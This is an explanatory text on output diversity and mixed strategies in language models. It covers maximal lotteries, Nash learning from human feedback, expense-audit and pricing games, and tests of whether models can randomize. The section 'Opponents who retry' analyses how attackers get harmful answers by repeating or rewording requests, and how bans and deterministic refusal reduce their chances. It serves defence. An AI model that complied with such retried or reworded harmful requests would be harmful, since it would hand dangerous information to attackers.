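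Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on instruction-following tasks, 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two programming benchmarks. A trainer who measures variety across all answers can therefore mistake better accuracy for a loss of good solutions.

Measures of wording can also miss a loss of variety in meaning. On story prompts, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Turning off the reasoning it writes before answering lowered accuracy on harder tasks and restored almost none of the lost variety, which suggests that the narrowing is in the model's parameters rather than its answer format.

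### A diagnostic table

To use the table below, a trainer needs checkpoints from every stage, the same questions and sampling settings for each, and a definition of when two answers count as different.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Variety is already low when reward training starts | Narrow examples or too many passes through them | Compare checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning; try averaging an early and a late one |
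| Tied answers separate in favor of the initial favorite, even with large groups | The factor p in the plain gradient | Track the log-odds of known correct answers; repeat a small version with the natural gradient |
| Runs with different random seeds settle on different answers | Sampling noise | Repeat with more seeds and larger groups |
| All runs settle on an answer the starting model rarely gave | A hidden difference in reward, such as a bonus for length or format | Compare the full rewards of answers that should tie |
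| The trained policy matches the calculated optimum but is still too narrow | The objective | Change the reward, the reference model or β |
| Variety falls overall but not among correct answers | Training removed errors | Measure correct answers separately |
| Pass@1 rises and pass@k falls | Success has become more uneven across questions | Plot the success rate of each question before and after training |
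| Wording varies but the ideas repeat | The diversity measure counts words | Compare meanings, methods or program structure |

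## Deciding whether a language-model task is one-player or adversarial

Whether a trainer should try to restore lost variety depends on how people will use the answers. The same model may solve an equation, suggest names for a shop and haggle over a price, and these tasks call for different amounts of randomness. To classify a task, we need to know who responds to the output, when they respond, and whether the score depends on one output or on several together.

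| Task | Who responds, and when | What counts | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to a checkable question | A fixed checker, after the answer | Whether that answer is right | Always give the answer most likely to be right |
| Several attempts, lists of ideas, a series of stories | One user, who sees the whole set | The best item, or the variety of the set | Different outputs, planned where possible and random otherwise |
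| Open-ended answers for many people | Each user separately | The quality of each answer and how alike they are | Spread good answers across users |
| Answers judged by majority comparison | Voters, who compare the answer with a rival | How often it wins | The answer that beats all others, or a lottery if there is none |
| Audits, competing prices, hidden moves | An opponent who knows the policy but not the draw | The result of each round | An equilibrium mix |
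| Harmful requests | An attacker who can retry for free | Whether any attempt works | Refuse every time |

### One answer and a fixed checker

A programming question with automatic tests is a one-player task. The tests stay the same whatever the model tends to write, so a deterministic policy that always gives the answer most likely to pass is enough.

Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee this policy, because a model that always writes its most likely next token can miss its most likely answer. Suppose that with sampling on, a model begins 60% of its responses with "By" and 40% with "Let". The responses that begin with "By" are split equally among three answers, while those that begin with "Let" all give a fourth. The fourth answer has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, but with sampling off, the model always begins with "By" and never gives the fourth answer.

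The checker can also change between training runs, since a developer who finds a model exploiting a loophole will probably close the loophole before the next run. The rules are still fixed within each run, so the task remains one-player.

### Several outputs for one user

When a user wants several attempts or a list of ideas, the score depends on the whole set. In the earlier example with two independent attempts, mixing raised the score because the model couldn't identify the right answer. For lists of ideas, variety can raise the score even when one kind of idea is better on average.

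Suppose a safe idea is always worth 6 to the user. A risky idea is worth 10 with a probability of 20% and 2 otherwise, which averages 3.6. A user who wants a single idea should get the safe one. But if the user asks for five and keeps the best, the value of the list depends on its make-up:

| List | Average value of the best idea |
|---|---|
| Five safe ideas | 6.0 |
| Three risky, two safe | 8.0 |
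| Four risky, one safe | 8.4 |
| Five risky ideas | 7.4 |

This assumes that the risky ideas succeed or fail independently, so they have to be different ideas, not versions of the same one. The best list always contains four risky ideas and one safe one, so the model can plan it without randomizing.

Creative writing works the same way. A parent who wants one bedtime story cares only about that story, but one who wants a new story every night also cares about avoiding repetition. The model can avoid repeating earlier stories if they are in its context. Otherwise, only chance or an instruction from the user can make tonight's story different.

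### One model, many users

Thousands of users may get the same answer even if no single user sees it twice. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They sampled 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models, then used a program to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If two responses mean nearly the same thing, their lists have a similarity close to 1.

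For 79% of model and request combinations, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

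Responses to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for these scores because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of same-request pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

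The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time, for which Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of responses, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, and the rest used many rarer images. The responses do cluster heavily, but time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

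Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. The river is an old human metaphor for time, so a group of people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. The studies also don't compare models before and after reward training, so we can't tell from them whether that training caused the sameness.

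### Why average ratings miss sameness

Suppose a thousand people each ask for a metaphor and rate the one they get. If R(y) is the average rating of metaphor y, the expected rating across users is

Σ π(y) R(y).

The expected rating is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some deterministic policy maximizes it. If fifty metaphors all have an average rating of 4.2, a model that gives everyone the same one scores 4.2, and so does a model that uses all fifty. Each person rates one metaphor without knowing what the others received, so even people who would dislike the repetition can't mark it down.

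To register sameness, the score has to include a comparison between users. Suppose one metaphor averages 4.2 and another 4.0, and we subtract one point times the chance that two randomly chosen users get the same metaphor. If the model gives the first with probability p, the score is

4.2p + 4.0(1 − p) − [p² + (1 − p)²].

The score is highest at p = 0.55, where the mix scores 3.6, compared with 3.2 for always giving the better metaphor. The service could draw the metaphor at random or choose it from the user's account number, since only the share of users who get each metaphor matters.

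Whether to subtract anything depends on the request. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of water should get the same answer, but job applicants who ask for an opening line have a reason to want different ones, because employers will see the lines side by side.

Reward models can worsen the concentration if they give different scores to answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that scores from reward models and language-model judges matched the human averages less well among responses of similar quality. Some of that drop is statistical, because correlations usually fall when the range of ratings is narrower. But even a small difference in reward matters when the KL penalty is weak, as the earlier odds calculation showed.

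Users can recover some variety by changing the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

### When preferences run in a circle

People often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score each one, so trainers collect comparisons. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to these comparisons and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. The usual reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score and the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores.

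Majority preferences can form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, which scores cannot represent because they always put answers in order. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The majority margin is the share who prefer one answer minus the share who prefer the other, so A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.2, and C beats A by 0.4.

Whichever answer a model always gives, a majority would rather have had a different one. We can treat this as a zero-sum game in which two players each choose an answer and the payoff is the margin. If the opponent gives the answers with probabilities a, b and c, the three replies earn

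- A: 0.6b − 0.4c
- B: 0.2c − 0.6a
- C: 0.4a − 0.2b

The game is the same for both players, so its value is 0. Setting all three payoffs to 0 gives b = 2a and c = 3a, so in equilibrium each player gives A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/2. When three answers form a cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

This mix is a maximal lottery, a distribution over options that no other option or distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. Other policies lose to something:

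| Policy | Strongest reply | Average margin of defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.40 |
| Always B | A | 0.60 |
| Always C | B | 0.20 |
| Each answer one time in three | A or C | 0.07 |
| Maximal lottery | None | 0 |

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with enough data and a free choice of scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. Here A and C both win 55% of their comparisons and B wins 40%, so a model trained to maximize this reward would avoid B. The maximal lottery instead gives B a third of the probability, because B is the only answer that beats C.

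A judge with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in the cycle, so if every judge had one, the margins would add up to at most 1. Here they add up to 1.2, so some of the judges must have cyclic preferences themselves, perhaps because they use a different criterion for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds test data this way, taking real responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness and comparing each pair on a different quality.

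Slightly smaller margins can arise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose four of twelve people rank the answers A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and five rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 4. The margins are in the same proportions as before, so the maximal lottery is the same.

The opponent in this game can be imaginary, standing for every other policy the trainer could have chosen. A trainer who only wants a high average score has no reason to play this game. The opponent is real if, for example, two companies compete on a leaderboard where people compare their models' answers side by side, and each company can adapt to the other.

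### Nash learning from human feedback

Listing every possible answer and solving the game is impossible for a language model. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose learning the equilibrium by self-play instead. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best in the worst case:

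maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

At each training step, the current policy and an opponent each write an answer. A preference model compares the two, and its estimate is the current policy's reward. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. Like the methods that pull a game player towards a reference, this makes the current policy converge, here to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty. The proof covers policies with a separate probability for each answer.

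Munos and colleagues give an example in which one group of people prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a reward model scores answer 1 highest, and training on that reward alone would always produce it. If the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, answer 2 scores highest instead. The equilibrium probabilities of answers 1, 2 and 3 barely change, from 34%, 34% and 32% to 33%, 33% and 34%.

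*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a fixed prompt with a limited set of answers and no KL penalty, the equilibrium of Nash learning is the maximal lottery. This equilibrium can still be a single answer. In one of the paper's examples, two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red has the highest Borda score, so a reward model gives it the highest reward, and maximizing that reward can lead to always answering red. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the Nash equilibrium is to always answer blue.

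### When the equilibrium is a single answer

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when one answer beats every other by a majority. They assume that no two answers tie and that the KL penalty is close to zero.

If one answer beats all the others, a policy that always gives it wins more than half its comparisons against any policy that sometimes gives something else. If there is no such answer, every answer loses to some other one, so a policy that always gives the same answer wins less than half its comparisons against some opponent. The equilibrium policy wins at least half against every opponent, so it must mix answers.

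A cycle alone doesn't make mixing necessary. Liu and colleagues describe four answers where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, but the fourth beats each of them with 51–53% of the vote. The equilibrium is to always give the fourth answer. To decide whether mixing is needed, a trainer should therefore check whether one answer beats all the others.

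Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely such a winner is. They assume each person draws a ranking at random, picking answers one at a time with chances proportional to fixed weights. As the number of answers grows and the number of people stays fixed, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 and the chance of a winner approaches 0. With three people, the chance of a winner falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

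This result concerns small panels and very large sets of answers. Suppose one answer has a weight of 10 and a thousand rivals each have a weight of 1. In the wider population, 91% of people prefer the best answer to any given rival, so it is a clear winner. But on a panel of three people, each rival has about a 2.3% chance of beating the best answer by getting at least two votes, so on average about 23 of the thousand will beat it. The panel's small size is the only reason it has no winner.

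In research on elections, however, a review of 37 studies concluded that cycles are possible but probably not widespread. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites this review, along with simulations with 15 voters in which an outright winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty. Language models have far more than fifty possible answers, though most are paraphrases or clearly worse.

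Cycles do seem common when a comparison combines different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models in pairs on measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and prefers the model that wins on at least two of three measures. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of 57 subjects. But the study used measurements to compare whole models, so we can't infer from it, or from the election studies, how often people's preferences over answers to a real prompt lack a winner.

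### For and against choosing answers by lottery

One argument for maximal lotteries is that adding an exact duplicate of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others. If someone adds a copy of B to the cycle above, A wins an average of 63% of its comparisons and C wins 50%, so a reward model that had scored them equally would now score A higher. The maximal lottery still gives A 1/6 and C 1/2, and B and its copy share the remaining 1/3. This matters for language models because they can phrase one idea in many ways. But Halpern and colleagues warn that the lottery can change when the copies are only nearly identical.

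Brandl and colleagues prove that, given a few technical assumptions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two conditions. First, if two groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group must accept it too. Second, adding variants of one option must not change the probabilities of the others.

Maximal lotteries also limit the loss in average satisfaction when comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. When η is large, the best achievable average satisfaction is at most about η/2 times what the maximal lottery achieves. No rule that uses only such comparisons can guarantee a smaller ratio, and always giving the answer the reward model scores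 highest can lead to a ratio of about η or more.

The main objection is that people may not accept chance as a reason for a decision. A patient who learns that a random draw chose the advice about their medicine could reasonably complain. Brandl and colleagues agree that lotteries would be very controversial in a presidential election, but think they suit small decisions that recur often, such as where a group of colleagues has lunch. The luck evens out over many lunches, but it can't when a decision is made only once.

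*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that random rules are often less transparent, and that voters may feel uneasy if widely rejected options have some chance of winning. It suggests publishing a short list, possibly with repeats, and drawing one entry, with each equally likely. For the cycle above, the list A, B, B, C, C, C reproduces the maximal lottery exactly. The worry about rejected options applies less to maximal lotteries than to some other random rules, because maximal lotteries never choose an option if everyone prefers the same alternative to it.

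A maximal lottery also doesn't give minorities a proportional share. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the lottery always gives that one. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explores changing the game's payoffs to fix this, and proves that no smooth transformation of the pairwise preferences can guarantee an equilibrium matching a chosen target distribution. A designer who wants proportional answers has to aim for them directly, for example by training separate policies for different groups and sampling among them.

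Measurement error can also make preferences look cyclic when they aren't. With 25 raters, a measured preference of 60% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If a majority actually preferred C to B in the cycle above, C would beat both other answers and the equilibrium would be to always give C. Before using a lottery, a trainer should check that the smallest margin in the cycle is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

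The model can often avoid the lottery by asking the user. In the group of twelve, no answer wins a majority against every alternative, but each person has a favorite. Once the model knows whom it is answering, the task is one-player again.

### Opponents who adapt

In some tasks the opponent is real. Suppose a model reviews expense claims and can check only some of them. A false claim earns an employee $100 if nobody checks it and costs $400 if someone does. If the model checks a fraction q of the claims, a false claim earns an average of

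100(1 − q) − 400q = 100 − 500q.

Employees no longer gain by cheating once q reaches 20%, provided they can't predict which claims the model will check. If the model always checks claims over $500 and never checks smaller ones, employees will learn to claim $499.

Pricing can require mixing too. Suppose two shops each have 20 loyal customers, and another 60 people buy from whichever shop is cheaper. Nobody will pay more than $10, and the goods cost the shops nothing. If one shop always charges the same price, the other can undercut it by a penny or, if that price is very low, charge its own loyal customers $10. At equilibrium, each shop picks its price at random between $2.50 and $10, charging less than $4 half the time. Each earns an average of $200, the same as it would earn selling only to its loyal customers at $10. A shop without a rival can always charge $10.

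Bargaining resembles bluffing in poker. If a buyer's agent says "final offer" only when that's true, sellers will believe it, so it could gain by bluffing, but if it says so every time, sellers will ignore it. The agent has to limit its bluffs for sellers to give the phrase some weight, and it can't bluff at all if its designers forbid lying. Bargaining isn't zero-sum, since both sides lose when a good deal fails, so the equilibrium guarantee for zero-sum games doesn't apply.

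All three cases must still pass the timing test. For example, if one shop can see the other's price each morning before setting its own, choosing that price at random no longer hides it.

### Opponents who retry

An attacker who asks a model for dangerous information can often ask again after a refusal. Suppose the model refuses 99% of the time, with a fresh random draw for each request. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is

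1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

This is the formula for pass@k, but here the extra attempts help the attacker. To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 1%, the model would have to comply with at most about one request in 10,000.

Two models might each comply with 1% of harmful requests on average. One decides at random each time, so an attacker who repeats any request 100 times will probably succeed. The other is deterministic and always complies with the same 1% of requests, so an attacker who picks one request and repeats it has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding. The defender is better off with the deterministic model.

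The deterministic model is not safe either, because an attacker can reword the request. If each of 100 wordings has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is again 63%. Determinism only stops the attacker from gaining by repeating the same wording, so the defender also has to lower the chance that any given wording works.

The expense claims are different because getting caught costs money. An employee who files 100 false claims is almost certain to face a check, and loses $400 each time. A defender can also penalize failure by closing accounts. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker permanently banned, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%, however many attempts the attacker plans.

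A defender can choose at random which accounts to investigate, because an attacker can't undo an investigation by trying again. But a model should not decide at random whether to answer a harmful request, because an attacker can repeat the request until the model answers.

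## Testing whether a language model can play a mixed strategy

A model that audits expense claims has to work out the right mix, which was to check 20% of claims in the earlier example, and then carry it out, so that every claim has a 20% chance of being checked. A model may be able to do only one of these. It might calculate 20% correctly and then check nothing, or follow any percentage exactly but choose the wrong one.

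### Why random words don't make random choices

A language model gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Random drawing therefore produces the intended mixed strategy only if the scores already give the right probabilities. To answer "Left" a quarter of the time and "Right" otherwise, the network has to score "Right" higher than "Left" by ln 3, or about 1.10.

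Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose among options with stated probabilities. The scores of its top two options differed by 3.75 to more than 16. A gap of 14 makes the first option 1.2 million times as likely as the second. A user would have to raise the sampling temperature to about 17 to get a 70–30 split from that gap, but the maximum setting is 2.

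A model that reasons before answering has often chosen an action by the time it writes its answer. Random sampling can then change the action only by changing the reasoning. If every sampled line of reasoning leads to the same action, the model plays that action every time.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability because an attacker would adapt. An even mix stops a quarter of attacks, so the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, each model had at least one server that it almost never inspected. An attacker who targeted the least-inspected server would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two. The prompt had given the models the right mix, so their failure was in carrying it out.

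### Six models in a lopsided game

Foster tested the two skills separately in three models with public weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), none of which was its developer's strongest.

For the first skill, the models played the lopsided version of matching pennies described earlier, in both roles, with Row's multiplier k set to 2, 4 or 8. The prompt listed the payoffs and described a single choice against another participant, with no mention of equilibrium and no instruction to randomize. For the second skill, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter otherwise.

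Models often choose an option because it has a certain letter or comes first. Foster therefore wrote each prompt in 12 versions, using three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning them to the actions, and both orders. Foster collected each reply in a new conversation, with 40 per version from the open models and 10 from the commercial ones.

At k = 8, Row should still play Top half the time. When the six models reasoned first, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much like the people in the 2001 experiment. Column should play Left 12.5% of the time, and the models' rates ranged from 0% for Gemini to 47% for Nemotron.

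Foster read a sample of 68 replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. In all 16 replies from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly, then argued for a single action instead of randomizing. As Column, the models sometimes chose Right because the equilibrium gives it more weight, as if the probabilities ranked the actions. Other times they reasoned that both actions earned the same and chose Left because it raised the players' combined earnings. Gemma's overall frequency of Left, 15%, was close to the equilibrium only because its replies split between these two arguments.

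Choosing an action without randomizing isn't clearly irrational in a single game against a stranger, since it doesn't lower the expected payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. When many players choose this way for private reasons, their choices can look random, as in Harsanyi's purification, but copies of one model share most of their reasons. At k = 8, two copies playing Row with the same prompt chose the same action 90–99% of the time, compared with 50% at equilibrium. An opponent who has met one copy can therefore predict the others.

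This justification doesn't apply to the task with stated probabilities, which has no opponent and gives the mix in the prompt. When the two probabilities were unequal, four of the six reasoning models chose the more likely letter every time, and the other two did so in about 99% of replies. This doesn't follow the instruction, although it would be the best policy for guessing the coloured light.

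### What a random-number tool fixes

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and left it to them whether to use it and how to turn the number into a choice. Each cell with an arrow shows the result without the tool and then with it. The two middle columns are for k = 8. The opponent's gain is averaged over both roles and all the payoffs, and is shown as a percentage of what the opponent earns at equilibrium.

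| Model | Error with stated probabilities, in points | Row plays Top (equilibrium: 50%) | Game decisions that used the tool | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 95% → 55% | 99% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 98% → 58% | 85% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 99% → 78% | 38% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 → 1.4 | 99% → 74% | 56% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
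| Gemma 4 | 17.6 → 0.9 | 99.7% → 99% | 2% | 24.1% → 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 → 1.0 | 97% → 53% | 93% | 56.2% → 13.7% |

With the tool, the errors of 0.9 to 3.0 points are about what chance alone would produce if the models followed the probabilities exactly. So all six models could play a mixed strategy once they had a source of randomness.

The models still didn't always choose the right mix. Gemma used the tool in nearly every game at k = 2, where the payoffs favor neither action, but almost never at k = 8. Nemotron used it in 93% of decisions at k = 8 and still gave its opponents the largest gain, partly because it chose Left 31% of the time when playing as Column.

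Opponents of Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron could still gain 4–14%. For Haiku and Luna, Foster couldn't distinguish the gain from zero. But Luna's estimate is nearly the same as Qwen's, and its margin of error is wider because he collected a quarter as many replies from Luna as from Qwen.

### Is reward training to blame?

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares versions of Llama 3.1 before and after post-training. The models played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game with seven locations. Their opponent was a program that read each model's probabilities for its next move and chose the best reply. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The middle three rows are successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe.

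| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even mix | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own post-training | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

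Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered all four scores. In hide-and-seek, it lowered scores by 45–52 points. DPO lowered them by another 32–36 points, and reinforcement learning by only 3–5. But in a separate test where the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, fine-tuning made the larger model's frequencies slightly more even.

Jang and colleagues found the same order in another family, OLMo 2. They measured how much probability would have to move to turn a model's answers into the requested distribution. This distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. In Mistral 7B, whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45. More training doesn't always increase the distance. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.20 for the base model, 0.17 for a version trained on trillions of additional tokens,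 mostly code, and 0.54 for the version trained to follow instructions.

A model can therefore lose much of its ability to mix without being trained on any reward, which fits the earlier finding that much of a model's variety disappears before reinforcement learning starts. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer is the cause, but they tested only finished models and so couldn't tell which training stage was responsible. Reinforcement learning may do more harm in models that go through much more of it than Tulu or OLMo 2 did. The base models weren't good at rock-paper-scissors either, since they did worse than a perfectly even mix, which would have broken even.

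When Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. When the requested probability was just above 50%, they switched to "1". In a more practical test, a stretch of genetic code matched two genes equally well, and the model had to assign it to one of them with probabilities proportional to earlier counts. All five models reasoned that they should choose the first gene 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

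### Right frequencies in a predictable order

If a model can see its earlier choices, it may reach the right frequencies by following a pattern. Foster had models make ten choices in a row with a record of the previous ones. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six models chose each letter about equally often, but they did so by switching letters 80–99% of the time, so an opponent who bet on a switch would win most rounds. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while random choice would produce that split only about a quarter of the time.

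In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had language models play 50-round games of matching pennies. Three larger models closely matched the equilibrium frequencies by alternating between heads and tails, while a smaller one drifted towards a single action. If both players alternate but always show opposite sides, each shows heads half the time, yet the same player wins every round. Something like this happened in some of the runs without random sampling.

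The matching pennies prompt also stated the 50–50 equilibrium, so the larger models may only have been following the prompt. In 12 randomly generated games with only a mixed equilibrium and neutral action names (Circle and Square), none of the four models came near the equilibrium.

### A test procedure

These results suggest the following test for a model that will face real opponents.

1. Use a game with a known equilibrium and unfamiliar payoffs. Gemini named the researchers behind the 2001 experiment in up to 42% of Foster's replies for a given role and multiplier, so it may have been recalling their results. Vary a payoff that should change only the other player's mix, as he did with k.

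2. Start a new conversation for each decision. If the deployed model will see its earlier moves, test that separately with whole sequences.

3. Give the actions neutral names, and balance both names and order. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three large models cooperated in at least 89% of rounds when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but in only 36–52% when the same actions were called Circle and Square. Test in the language of use too. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 picked fairly even random integers in English but collapsed in Chinese.

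4. Calculate frequencies for each version of the prompt before pooling them. At k = 2, Gemma played Top exactly half the time as Row, a perfect score, because it chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. With 40 replies per version, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, enough to detect a model that always does the same thing but not a 55–45 split.

5. Check the order of moves. Count how often the model switches, compare the variation between sequences with what chance would produce, and see whether moves depend on the last result. The aligned Llama models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

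6. Measure what an opponent could win. Use half the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, and the other half to score it. Choosing and scoring on the same replies would make even a perfect player look exploitable: with ten tosses of a fair coin, an opponent who picked the best reply afterwards would appear to win 0.25 pennies a round. For sequences, train the opponent to predict the next move and score it on new games. As with the Go programs, the result is only a lower bound on exploitability.

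7. Repeat the test with stated probabilities, then with a program making the draw. A model that fails the first test but does well in the game once a program draws needs a randomizer. If opponents still profit when the draw is reliable, the model is choosing the wrong mix.

### When an external randomizer is enough

A language model doesn't need to work out the right mix or sample from it if the designer already knows the mix and a program makes the random draw and enforces the result. For example, a program can select 20% of expense claims at random and send only those to the model.

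If nobody knows the mix in advance, the model can state probabilities and a program can draw the action from them. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average distance from a requested distribution was 0.52 when it answered one call at a time and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities. Those prompts gave the distribution, but in a game the model has to find it. The designer can check a stated mix by calculating the opponent's best reply to it, or use a game solver to find the mix instead.

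Letting the model make the draw, even with a tool, is riskier than having a program put a fresh random number in the prompt. The model might ignore the tool, or redraw after some results but not others. A player who should choose Top half the time, but redraws once after getting Bottom, will choose Top 75% of the time. The tool can also fail. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write code to generate a random number, the sandbox seemed to start from the same seed on every call and kept returning the same result. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could reliably turn a random number in the prompt into an even choice among ten options.

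If no outside source of randomness is available, the model can try to make its own. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell it to write a random string and calculate its choice from the characters, for example by adding up their numeric codes and taking the remainder after division by 3. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, whereas it lost when simply told to choose at random. But *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 often began its strings with the same eight characters. An opponent with access to the same model could look for such patterns, so this method is better suited to varying harmless answers than to protecting a server.

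Access to a source of randomness also doesn't ensure that a model randomizes when it should. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, gave five models a random suggestion in every round of a game where choosing evenly among the remaining moves is an equilibrium. The weaker models ignored the suggestions, while the stronger ones followed them mainly when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium and the opponent was also strong. Against weak, predictable opponents, the stronger models stopped randomizing, which is the right response to an opponent who doesn't adapt, and won more.
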